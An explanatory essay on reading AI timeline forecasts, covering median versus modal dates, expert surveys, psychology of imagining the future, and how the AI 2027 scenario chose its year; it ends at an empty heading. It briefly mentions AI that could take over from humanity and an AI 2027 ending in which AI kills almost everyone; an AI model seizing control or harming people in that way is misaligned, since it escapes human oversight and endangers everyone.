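# From a median date for transformative AI to a picture of the future

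## What a median date says and what it leaves out

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are at least comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies disagree about when it will arrive. The careful ones give a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when AI will reach a stated milestone. Most readers see only one number from that distribution, usually the median date, by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone.

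A median date is useful for comparing forecasters or tracking how one person's views change. It is much less useful for choosing a career or drafting an employment law, because it does not describe how people will work, govern or live when the date comes. Some forecasters therefore turn their dates into scenarios, which are coherent accounts of one possible course of events. A scenario built on a date depends on the distribution and the definition behind that date, and both are easy to misread.

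The definition of transformative AI has been loose from the start. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 wrote of AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers wanted something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a system counts once it is capable of bringing about such a change, even if it is still in a laboratory. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, suggests rough markers: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord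 does not think the vagueness makes the concept useless. People can plan for transformative AI without agreeing on exactly where it begins, although the question becomes more awkward once the change is under way.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster believes, at the start of 2027, that the number of years until transformative AI, T, follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 and a log standard deviation of 1. This means the logarithm of T follows a bell curve, so T = 6 × e^Z, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The chance of arrival within t years is Φ(ln(t/6)), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

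A percentile date is the date by which transformative AI has the stated chance of arriving. For the 10th percentile, Z is −1.28, so the wait is 6 × 0.278, or about 1.7 years, which gives August 2028. The other dates are calculated the same way.

| Point in the invented distribution | Years from the start of 2027 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.7 | August 2028 |
| 25th percentile | 3.1 | January 2030 |
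| Median (50th percentile) | 6.0 | end of 2032 |
| 75th percentile | 11.8 | October 2038 |
| 90th percentile | 21.6 | mid-2048 |

The distribution is lopsided because the wait cannot be shorter than zero but could be very long. The forecaster gives a 24% chance of arrival before 2030, which is less than half the median wait, and the same chance of arrival after 2038, which is more than double the median wait. The first 24% falls within three years, while the second is spread over all the years after 2038. The mode, the single most likely value, therefore comes before the median. The most likely calendar year is 2029, with a chance of about 11%, while the chance of arrival during 2032, the median year, is only about 7%.

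Setting a scenario in the modal year is different from setting it in the median year. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, followed its writers' mode, which was earlier than their median. A writer can set a scenario in the modal year without thinking transformative AI will probably arrive by then. In the invented forecast, the chance that it will have arrived by the end of 2029 is only 24%.

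In his Forethought essay, Ord complains that almost everyone who is told "four years" understands something like three to five. A listener who treated the invented median that way, as five to seven years, would have caught 13% of the probability. People also tend to think they can start complaining if the named year arrives and nothing has happened. Yet the invented forecaster gave even odds that January 2033 would come without transformative AI. If it did, and there was no other news, the new median would be October 2038. Published forecasts have much the same shape. Ord's own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading voice for early arrival, published a forecast early in 2026 with a peak in 2028 and a median of 2030.

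### The event behind the date

Two forecasters with identical views can also publish different medians if they ask about different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A total of 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

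An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task ought to be better at every job. The respondents did not answer that way. The median for every task was 2047 and the median for every occupation was 2116. The 10% dates were a decade apart as well, 2027 against 2037. Nor was 2023 an odd year:

| Survey year | Median, every task | Median, every occupation |
|---|---|---|
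| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made people more cautious. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that some respondents may have read "full automation" as requiring adoption, although the survey's wording ruled this out, or may have pictured physical work only when the question named occupations. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models drafted most of their text, make the first of these mistakes when they say the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment.

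Even for the same event, the answers depended on the form of the question. Half the respondents were given probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and asked for years, and the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. For machines better at every task, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%. That year need not match what the middle respondent believed. If half a panel were sure of the 2030s and half were sure of the 2090s, the averaged curve would reach 50% at the end of the 2030s and stay flat for fifty years, so its median would not represent either group's view.

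These figures are now out of date. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to Grace and colleagues' preprint. Respondents to a follow-up survey in December 2024 expected this in about 2054. Yet AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, Todd reports, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

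More recent forecasts also span a wide range of years. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records on shorter-term questions, said 2047.

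The median date is conditional, and half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their unconditional median between those years. These figures are rough because they combine medians of separate answers. The same panel also rated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to an impact on the scale of agriculture and 11% to one on the scale of the rise of humans. These total 35%, well above the roughly 20% that their other answers imply for AGI by 2039. Either many of them expect AI to transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI, or the two sets of answers are inconsistent.

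Six months later, with newer evidence about the pace of progress inside one AI company, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. The gap between 2027 and 2050 exists partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and partly because automating AI research and matching professionals across the whole economy are different events.

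### Capability, deployment, transformation

Sarma and colleagues propose sorting such forecasts by which of three stages they refer to. Capability existence is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when widely used products or workflows include that ability. The onset of societal transformation is when AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, and economists mostly forecast transformation. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could therefore both be right.

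The time between the stages is disputed. In American manufacturing, broad productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But Sarma and colleagues point out that companies can distribute software through the cloud almost at once, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself. They keep the three stages but warn planners not to assume that the gaps will be as long as before.

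The lag between laboratory capability and transformation can matter more than the forecast. Suppose the invented median, the end of 2032, refers to capability in a laboratory. With a two-year lag, transformation begins at the end of 2034. With a lag of 20 to 40 years, as with electrification, it begins between 2052 and 2072. The choice of lag therefore moves the date by 18 to 38 years, which is about as much as the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles and possibly twice that.

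### Path, control and institutions

A forecaster could settle the event, the stage and the spread and still leave most of the future open, including what happens after AI crosses the threshold. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically after machines could outperform humans at every task. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The same arrival date could therefore be followed by dramatic change within two years or by change that takes a generation. A date for a capability also doesn't determine when other moments will come. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the time until AI has some effect in the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

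Who controls the systems depends heavily on what happens before they arrive. Ord's Forethought essay compares arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president, and the leading companies and main technologies would be familiar. By 2035 a burst bubble could have removed today's leading companies. Export controls might have pushed China into building a chip industry strong enough to pull ahead, or China might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips. Ord does not assign probabilities to these possibilities. The invented forecast gives about 10% to 2028 and 4% to 2035, so it includes both scenarios, but its median year describes neither of them.

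Institutions will have been changing too. Ord imagines double-digit unemployment by 2035 and a public far more willing to regulate AI than it is now. It is hard to predict from a date how officials would respond, partly because their response depends on what they think the date means. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

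The published dates already include some assumptions about how institutions will respond. For the 2047 figure, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they urge the industry to pause. Both forecasts depend on these assumptions. If governments or companies did stop the largest training runs, a median of 2027 or 2047 would no longer apply. That year passing without the predicted advance would then be little evidence of whether the forecaster had judged the technology well.

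## Why a future year is hard to imagine

A reader can know which event and stage a forecast refers to, and how uncertain its date is, and still be unable to imagine the year itself. Psychologists have proposed several reasons for this kind of difficulty. They tested these explanations on ordinary matters such as locking doors, saving for retirement and counting infections, so applying the results to AI forecasts is an inference. Some of the results are also much better supported than others.

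### Distance and abstraction

The best-known account is construal level theory. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman propose that people's mental representations of an event, or construals, are more abstract the further away the event is in time. A low-level construal is concrete and includes context and incidental detail, while a high-level construal keeps only the features that seem essential. A scientist might think of tomorrow's work as entering data and of next year's as advancing science. Trope and Liberman expect the same pattern for places far away, people unlike oneself and events that may never happen. Transformative AI is distant in at least two of these ways, because it is years off and uncertain.

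In an experiment that Liberman and Trope published in 1998, 32 participants imagined doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and chose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the options were "putting a key in the lock" and the more abstract "securing the house". The next-year group chose more of the abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. Later experiments by the same researchers had similar results. People sorted 38 objects for a camping trip into fewer groups when the trip was months away than when it was the coming weekend. People choosing a radio for music cared more about its sound, and less about its built-in clock, when they were choosing for the more distant future.

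Effects of that size would largely explain why "2032" brings to mind a phrase like "machines do the work" rather than an ordinary Tuesday, but they have replicated badly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the 1998 experiment with 2,941 people, part of a project involving laboratories in 27 countries and regions. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.16. On average, people told "next year" chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people told "tomorrow".

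When Calderon and colleagues asked participants from the project's other three experiments how distant a time felt, those asked about next year rated it as much further away than those asked about tomorrow rated tomorrow. Yet setting the 19 activities tomorrow or next year made little difference to how people described them. The predicted effect appeared for five activities and the opposite effect for five others. When the researchers dropped the fifth of participants who had failed a comprehension question, the confidence interval included zero. When they adjusted for the abstract descriptions also sounding nicer, the estimate rose to 0.12. They also tested uncertainty by telling people that a friend had either a 95% or a 5% chance of getting a job that would mean moving house. The probability had no detectable effect on how abstractly people described helping with the move.

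Other attempts at replication have also gone badly. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports replications of 20 randomly sampled studies, with 6,513 participants in all, and 19 of the replications failed.

The theory still has defenders. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply to the multi-laboratory project, attributes the failure to inattention, participants answering in a non-native language, poor translations and weak manipulations of distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study that both found an effect of time. *Association between abstraction level and time* (Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup, 2023) reports a related effect. Its reaction-time test suggested that people associate words about the future with abstract nouns, but showed little sign of such a link for words about the past.

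Distance in time may well have a real effect, then, and the questionnaire in the 1998 experiment measures only one aspect of abstraction. But a link between words is only indirect evidence of how people picture a year, and a difference of a third of an item out of 19 is too small to explain much of the difficulty. Comparing tomorrow with next year also can't show what happens six or twenty years out.

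### Images built from memories

D'Argembeau and Van der Linden (2004), in *Phenomenal Characteristics Associated with Projecting Oneself Back into the Past*, measured mental images more directly and over longer periods. They asked 40 students at the University of Liège to imagine four events in their own future, one good and one bad within the next year, and one good and one bad 5 to 10 years away. The students spent a minute on each event with their eyes closed, then rated it on scales from 1 to 7. The table combines the good and bad events.

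| Average rating of imagined events | Within a year | In 5 to 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sights, sounds, smells and tastes | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Clarity of the location | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Clarity of the time of day | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Feeling of living through the event | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The distant events were less vivid on every measure, but only by about half a point, and the students could still picture them. They were also more likely to see themselves as an observer would in distant events than in near ones. Their memories faded with distance in much the same way.

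However, the near and distant events were of different kinds. More than half of the good events within a year were successes at school or work, while those 5 to 10 years away were mostly weddings, children, successes at work and new houses. A student probably knows the room where next June's exam will be held, but may not know whom they would marry. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of familiarity. In a later study, D'Argembeau and Van der Linden found that the vividness of an imagined event depended largely on how familiar its places, people and objects were. Distance in time was instead related to the visual perspective from which people imagined the event.

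This fits Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis's 2007 proposal that people imagine future events by recombining pieces of remembered ones. Several kinds of evidence connect remembering and imagining the future. D'Argembeau (2006) notes that children begin to remember episodes and to imagine future ones at about the same age, three to four, and that patients who cannot recall their own past because of brain damage typically struggle to imagine their own future. D'Argembeau and Van der Linden also recount experimental work in which Williams and colleagues got people to retrieve general memories instead of specific ones, and their images of the future also became less specific.

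If people build images of the future from memories, they have few relevant memories to draw on when they imagine transformative AI. They remember offices, chatbots and films about robots. Nobody alive remembers the Industrial Revolution, let alone something larger and faster. This extension to AI is plausible, but these experiments did not test it, since participants answered questions about their own lives.

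A shortage of memories better explains why daily life in 2032 feels blank than why people misjudge that year's economy or politics, which they could reason about from history. In 2002, Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom described an amnesic patient who had great difficulty imagining his own future experiences but could anticipate public issues about as well as healthy people of his age. General knowledge seems to be enough for that kind of thinking.

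### Today's world with one thing changed

When people have little material to work from, they commonly start with the world they know and change one thing. They picture 2032 as today's office with a much better chatbot, or with nobody in it. The employer, the government, the price of a flat and the countries in the news all stay the same. This description rests on everyday observation, and none of the experiments above measured it. We would expect this pattern if people build images from memory, because changing one element of a familiar scene takes far less effort than making a new one.

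An economist who wants to know how a tax affects employment deliberately holds everything else constant to isolate the cause. Holding everything else constant works badly for picturing a future year, because everything else will have changed by then. The median wait in the invented forecast is six years. Someone in January 2021 who pictured 2027, also six years away, as the same world without the pandemic would have missed both ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

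A change as large as transformative AI would also disturb the things that people hold constant when they imagine the future. If software can do most office work, then office rents, commuter trains, income tax and the degrees that used to lead to those jobs are all in doubt. People who picture an empty office usually don't consider these further effects.

### Growth that outruns intuition

Another obstacle is that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people figures for five successive years and asked them to predict the figure five years later. One series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the tenth is 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

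*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes a simple model that fitted these answers. People behaved as if they multiplied by a constant factor each year, but the factor was far too small. If the true factor is e^b, theirs was αe^(βb), with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2. In the series above, b is 1. A person with α = 1 and β = 0.2 would multiply by e^0.2, or about 1.22, each year, and would take five years to get from 148 to about 400, which the real series does in one. Showing people more of the series did not help.

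Economists call the error exponential growth bias, which Stango and Zinman, who studied it in household finance, define as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) found that most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, and so grossly underestimated what they would have at retirement. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, cites studies that found the bias even among people with an advanced education in mathematics.

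*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) describes the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists kept citing, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. One problem is that five numbers do not determine the tenth. Most rapid growth in the real world eventually slows, so a low guess may reflect a sensible belief rather than a failure to multiply. Anyone who expects AI progress to slow can make the same defence.

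The explanation that people expect growth to slow does not work for some of the later experiments. Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in an almost straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Those days were already over, so a belief about future slowing could not have caused the error.

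Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told people the growth rate and asked them to estimate the result. In their scenario, 974 infections grew by 26% a day and reached about a million after 30 days. The median guess was 15,000. A second group received the same information as a doubling time of three days, and its median guess was 256,000, which is 17 times the first group's but still only a quarter of the right answer. The error was smaller when growth was 9% a day, where the true figure was about 13,000 and the median guess was 5,000.

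The direction of a series matters too. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors with shrinking numbers than with growing ones. With numerical series, about a quarter of participants gave answers that met the statistical standard. A forecaster could use both findings by reporting a doubling time instead of an annual growth rate, or by describing how fast the cost of a task is falling instead of how fast the number of affordable tasks is rising. It is a guess that this would help with AI forecasts, but it would be easy to test.

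Suppose that some measure of AI doubles every six months from the start of 2027, so that it rises from 1 to 4 in the first year. A person who extends that year's growth in a straight line adds 3 each year. By the end of 2029 the straight line gives 10, while the doublings give 64. By the end of 2032, the invented forecast's median date, the straight line gives 19 and the doublings give 4,096. People who make this mistake picture 2032 as only slightly different from 2028.

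The calculation doesn't show that any measure of AI will keep doubling for six years, or how much daily life would change if one did. A 4,096-fold increase in computing power, for instance, would not change anything a person notices at work by the same factor. Exponential growth bias could explain Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress, but forecasters could also have been wrong for other reasons.

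### Dates and delays

People respond differently to the same future moment depending on whether they see it as a date or a delay. Read, Frederick, Orsel and Rahman called this the date/delay effect in 2005. They studied discounting, which is how much less people value money because they must wait for it. People discounted less when they read a calendar date, such as October 17, than when they read the equivalent wait, such as six months.

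For someone reading the invented forecast on the day it came out, "the end of 2032" and "six years from now" refer to the same time. If the date/delay effect carries over to forecasts, the reader would give more weight to the consequences after seeing the year than after seeing the number of years. That is a large extrapolation, because the evidence concerns how people value money, not what they imagine. The effect is also separate from the gap that Grace and colleagues found between respondents who estimated years and those who estimated probabilities, since it appears when people merely read the same time in two forms.

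Readers may also count a delay from the wrong year. Someone who reads "six years from now" in a copied summary in 2029 may take it to mean 2035, even if the forecast was published earlier. A forecaster can avoid this by giving the date, the delay and the day of publication, which takes only a few more words.

### Too little to go on

There may be a simpler explanation for why readers can't picture the year. A median date contains almost no information about what that year will be like. Someone told only that a cousin's life would change completely in 2032 would have the same difficulty, however good their imagination.

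Trope and Liberman accept that people usually know less about the distant future. They suggest that people therefore learn to think vaguely about distant events, and keep doing so even when they have the same information as they would about near ones. So construal level theory, unlike the simpler explanation that people lack information, predicts that distance alone makes people think about an event more vaguely.

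That prediction did badly in the multi-laboratory project, where both groups read about the same 19 activities. The Liège students, by contrast, probably knew less about their distant events, and their images were less detailed. D'Argembeau and Van der Linden suggest that people have clearer ideas about what will happen to them soon, and may already be preparing for it. The two studies used different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it favours missing information over distance itself as the explanation.

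Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. The event is probably no easier to picture from that sentence alone than if it were dated 2045. An experiment could test whether such events are hard to picture because people lack information or because the events are far off. Researchers would give people the same milestone, dated either 2028 or 2045, with either a single sentence about it or a full page on prices, employers and laws. Each person would describe an ordinary working day in that year, and judges who did not know which version the person had read would count the specific details. If the problem is missing information, the page should help a great deal and the date should hardly matter. If distance in time itself makes events harder to picture, the descriptions of 2045 should stay vaguer even among people who had read the page.

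But exponential growth bias occurs even when people have all the information they need. The people who guessed 15,000 infections had the starting number, the growth rate and the number of days, which were enough to calculate the correct answer of a million. A writer who wants readers to picture a fast-changing year therefore has to do the multiplication for them and supply the facts that the date leaves out. Those facts have to come from further assumptions, and describing them vividly can make a future seem likelier than it is.

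## Choosing which futures to depict

A timeline spreads probability over many years, but a story has to put the arrival of transformative AI in one of them, so a writer has to choose which future to depict before filling in the details. The writer can use the modal year, the median year or several percentile dates, or write a set of scenarios that differ in more than their dates. Each choice suits a different purpose, and readers who aren't told which one the writer made often guess wrong.

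### One forecaster's distribution

Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030. According to Ord's Forethought essay, Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by the peak. His 80% interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

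Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term. The table adds the same split for the invented forecast from the first section, whose median is the end of 2032.

| When AI arrives | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 14% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 36% |
| Term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 19% |
| Later | 24% | 30% |

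(The last column adds up to 99% because of rounding.) In both forecasts, AI is most likely to arrive in the next term, but the chance that it arrives in some other term is almost two in three. Someone who planned only for the next term would be unprepared if AI came sooner and, if it came later, would miss whatever the extra time made possible.

Kokotajlo has since moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the group he founded. This milestone arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines slightly again in August, and the November update by Lifland and colleagues shortened them further.

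Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining the distribution to a smart policymaker. The policymaker would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance of falling outside even that range. In the Forethought essay, Ord accepts that this undersells the forecast, but he thinks it is a much better summary than "four years". He also suspects that giving single numbers makes people seem to disagree when they don't. Some people stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, and others reply that ten to twenty years is more likely, but both claims are true on Ord's own distribution.

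In the comments on the Forethought essay, a reader asked how to explain this to friends who don't think in distributions. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another commenter proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, and the first reader answered that three numbers would confuse most people. Ord's sentence is short and honest, but a novelist or a civil servant writing a scenario needs a specific year, which "before 2040" doesn't give them.

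### The case for the modal year

The modal year is the year most likely to be right. It also tends to come early, which makes the scenario easier to write because the writer already knows most of the companies, leaders and technologies that will be involved. An early scenario also shows the case people are least prepared for.

One commenter on the Forethought essay argues that most people working on AI risk should concentrate on early arrival, despite giving the full automation of AI research only a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter considers early arrival more dangerous, and also easier to plan for because the world will have changed less. The commenter also thinks that work aimed at early arrival is more likely to stay useful if AI comes late than the reverse, and that people think more concretely about the near future. The failed replications of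 construal level theory give reason to doubt that nearness alone has much effect, but familiarity with the near future could produce the same benefit.

Ord agrees that governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival. But in his Forethought essay, he worries that specialists already picture it so often that they neglect slow projects. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at roughly one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, but writing one would look pointless to someone who has read only scenarios set in 2028.

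A scenario set in the modal year may also contain too few surprises. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland explains that this happens when a writer always picks the most likely next event. Suppose something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month it most likely won't happen, so the story contains nothing strange. Yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97^36, or 67%. Lifland thinks he and his co-authors probably should have put more strange events into *AI 2027*, although critics could then have attacked those choices.

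A commenter on the Forethought essay compares this to planning a project. Someone may expect a project to take six months, but find that the steps add up to only four, because the six months include delays that are not on the list. In the same way, a story told step by step can easily finish before its writer's median date.

### How *AI 2027* got its year

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described AI agents that take over AI research and produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. When they began drafting in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and, as Scott Alexander admits in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying.

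Alexander suggested that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". This means there was about a 20% chance of things going at least that fast, so the scenario corresponds to the 20th percentile date. In the invented forecast, that date is August 2029, which falls in the modal year. A writer could therefore truthfully describe a 2029 scenario as "our most likely year" or as "earlier than we expect, with a one in five chance of being this fast", and give readers a very different impression in each case.

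Many readers never saw the second kind of description. Lifland told AXRP that the title helped draw more attention to the date than the authors had anticipated, and that some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median. In the comments on the Forethought essay, one reader called the choice "a bit disingenuous" and would have preferred a date between 2028 and 2030. The reader worried that if 2027 passed uneventfully, the public would dismiss the authors as always wrong. Ord expects some of this too. One of the scenario's authors replied that using the mode is fine as long as it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it.

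News coverage made the confusion worse. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists errors in articles by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*, among others. Several implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. Several also compared the old modal year with a newer model result or median, which exaggerated how much the authors' views had changed. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030. That is two to three years later than his earlier median of 2028, but comparing it with the modal year of 2027 makes the change look like three to four years. Reporters also attributed to Kokotajlo a graph based on Lifland's assumptions.

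Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. In November 2025 they wrote in a note added to the scenario's introduction that nobody knows exactly when AGI will come, that 2027 was their modal year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

The author's test, that the mode should fall between the 15th and 85th percentiles, seems reasonable. The invented forecast's modal year, 2029, more or less passes, since the chance of arrival is 14% by the start of the year and 24% by the end. Being open about the choice was harder. The introduction to *AI 2027* called the scenario a "best guess", and the title contained the year, so readers had little reason to look for a different year. *AI 2027* could have prevented much of the trouble by printing its authors' medians directly under the title.

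### The median and other percentile dates

A scenario set in the median year avoids this misunderstanding, because many people who hear a single year take it as the middle of the forecast. The writer also can't be accused of picking an alarming date. However, the writer has to explain why AI took that long. In the invented forecast, the end of 2032 comes three years after the modal year, so the scenario needs a cause for the delay, such as a failed training run, a shortage of chips or a restrictive law. Any particular obstacle is unlikely, and readers who find it implausible may reject the date too. A median scenario also gives no more sense of the forecast's spread than a modal one.

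Writing several scenarios, for instance at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates, shows the spread of the forecast. Planners can then check which of their plans would work for both an early and a late arrival. But this takes much more work than writing one scenario. Lifland told AXRP that moving the single story in *AI 2027* by even a year or two would have been a pretty large job.

The late date can also be too remote to describe. According to a commenter on the Forethought essay, the 80% intervals for superintelligence run from 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and from 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. Nobody can say much useful about daily life in 2195, but a writer can describe a nearer year in a world where superintelligence is still more than a century away. Writers could therefore use percentile dates differently, by keeping the calendar year fixed and varying how far away AI is.

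### The year 2033 in three worlds

Ord's comparison of arrival in 2028 and in 2035 shows how much the background could change. If transformative AI came in 2028, he would bet on something like *AI 2027*, in which a company recklessly starts a process of AI improving itself. By 2035 the technology might be unfamiliar, since large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. People who warn about AI might also have lost credibility after so many years without a catastrophe. The Forethought essay therefore advises people who take late arrival seriously to rely less on plans tailored to today's world, compromise less with the people who now run companies and governments, and spend less time on the daily AI news.

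The same exercise works for a single year. Suppose the invented forecast refers to the first AI, inside one company, that can do nearly all office work better than people, and that such AI then takes about three years to spread. The example below follows a payroll clerk at an American hospital in 2033. Its details are made up, and many others would fit the dates equally well.

If transformative AI arrived in August 2028, the 10th percentile date, it has been in general use for about two years by 2033. The hospital closed its payroll office in 2031. The former clerk lives partly on a federal payment, and much of the 2032 election was about the size of that payment. The leading AI companies are mostly ones people had heard of in 2026, because rivals had little time to overtake them. This is one of the better outcomes. In the *AI 2027* ending where companies race ahead, as Lifland summarises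 it for AXRP, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

If AI arrives at the end of 2032, the median date, the clerk has a fairly ordinary 2033, unlike the president. The clerk starts the year at the usual desk, checking the payroll that software prepares. Two colleagues have left and the hospital has not replaced them. A few thousand people in one company and in the government know about a system that could do the whole job. The president who takes office in January gets a briefing on it in the first week, and Congress has no bill ready. By December the stock market has swung wildly and the hospital is planning a trial.

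If transformative AI does not arrive until 2048, the 90th percentile date, something has probably held it back. Perhaps investors lost patience in 2029, or a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips. The clerk has better software than in 2026 but worries more about the hospital's budget. People remember the forecasts of the 2020s mainly as a joke. The clerk's daughter, who is 18 and has decided to study accounting, will be 33 when transformative AI arrives.

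Averaging the three worlds into one central picture can produce a future that resembles none of them. Suppose that the share of 2026's office workers who still do roughly the same job in 2033 is 10% in the early world, 85% in the median world and 90% in the late one. The average is 62%, which is 23 percentage points away from even the nearest world. A government that set up support for the other 38% would cover fewer than half of the displaced workers in the early world. In the other two, it would prepare for at least two and a half times as many as it needed to. Weighting the worlds by their probability would change the average, but the result could still be far from all three.

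Averaging the dates causes a different problem. The mean wait in the invented forecast is 6 × e^0.5, or 9.9 years, which gives late 2036. AI could arrive then, and 2033 would be a year of growing unease about three years beforehand. But that is a fourth world, and a depiction of it would leave out the unemployed clerk in the first and the student in the third. Averages are useful when many separate cases offset one another, as they do for an insurer, but a country will go through 2033 only once.

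### Scenarios that differ in more than date

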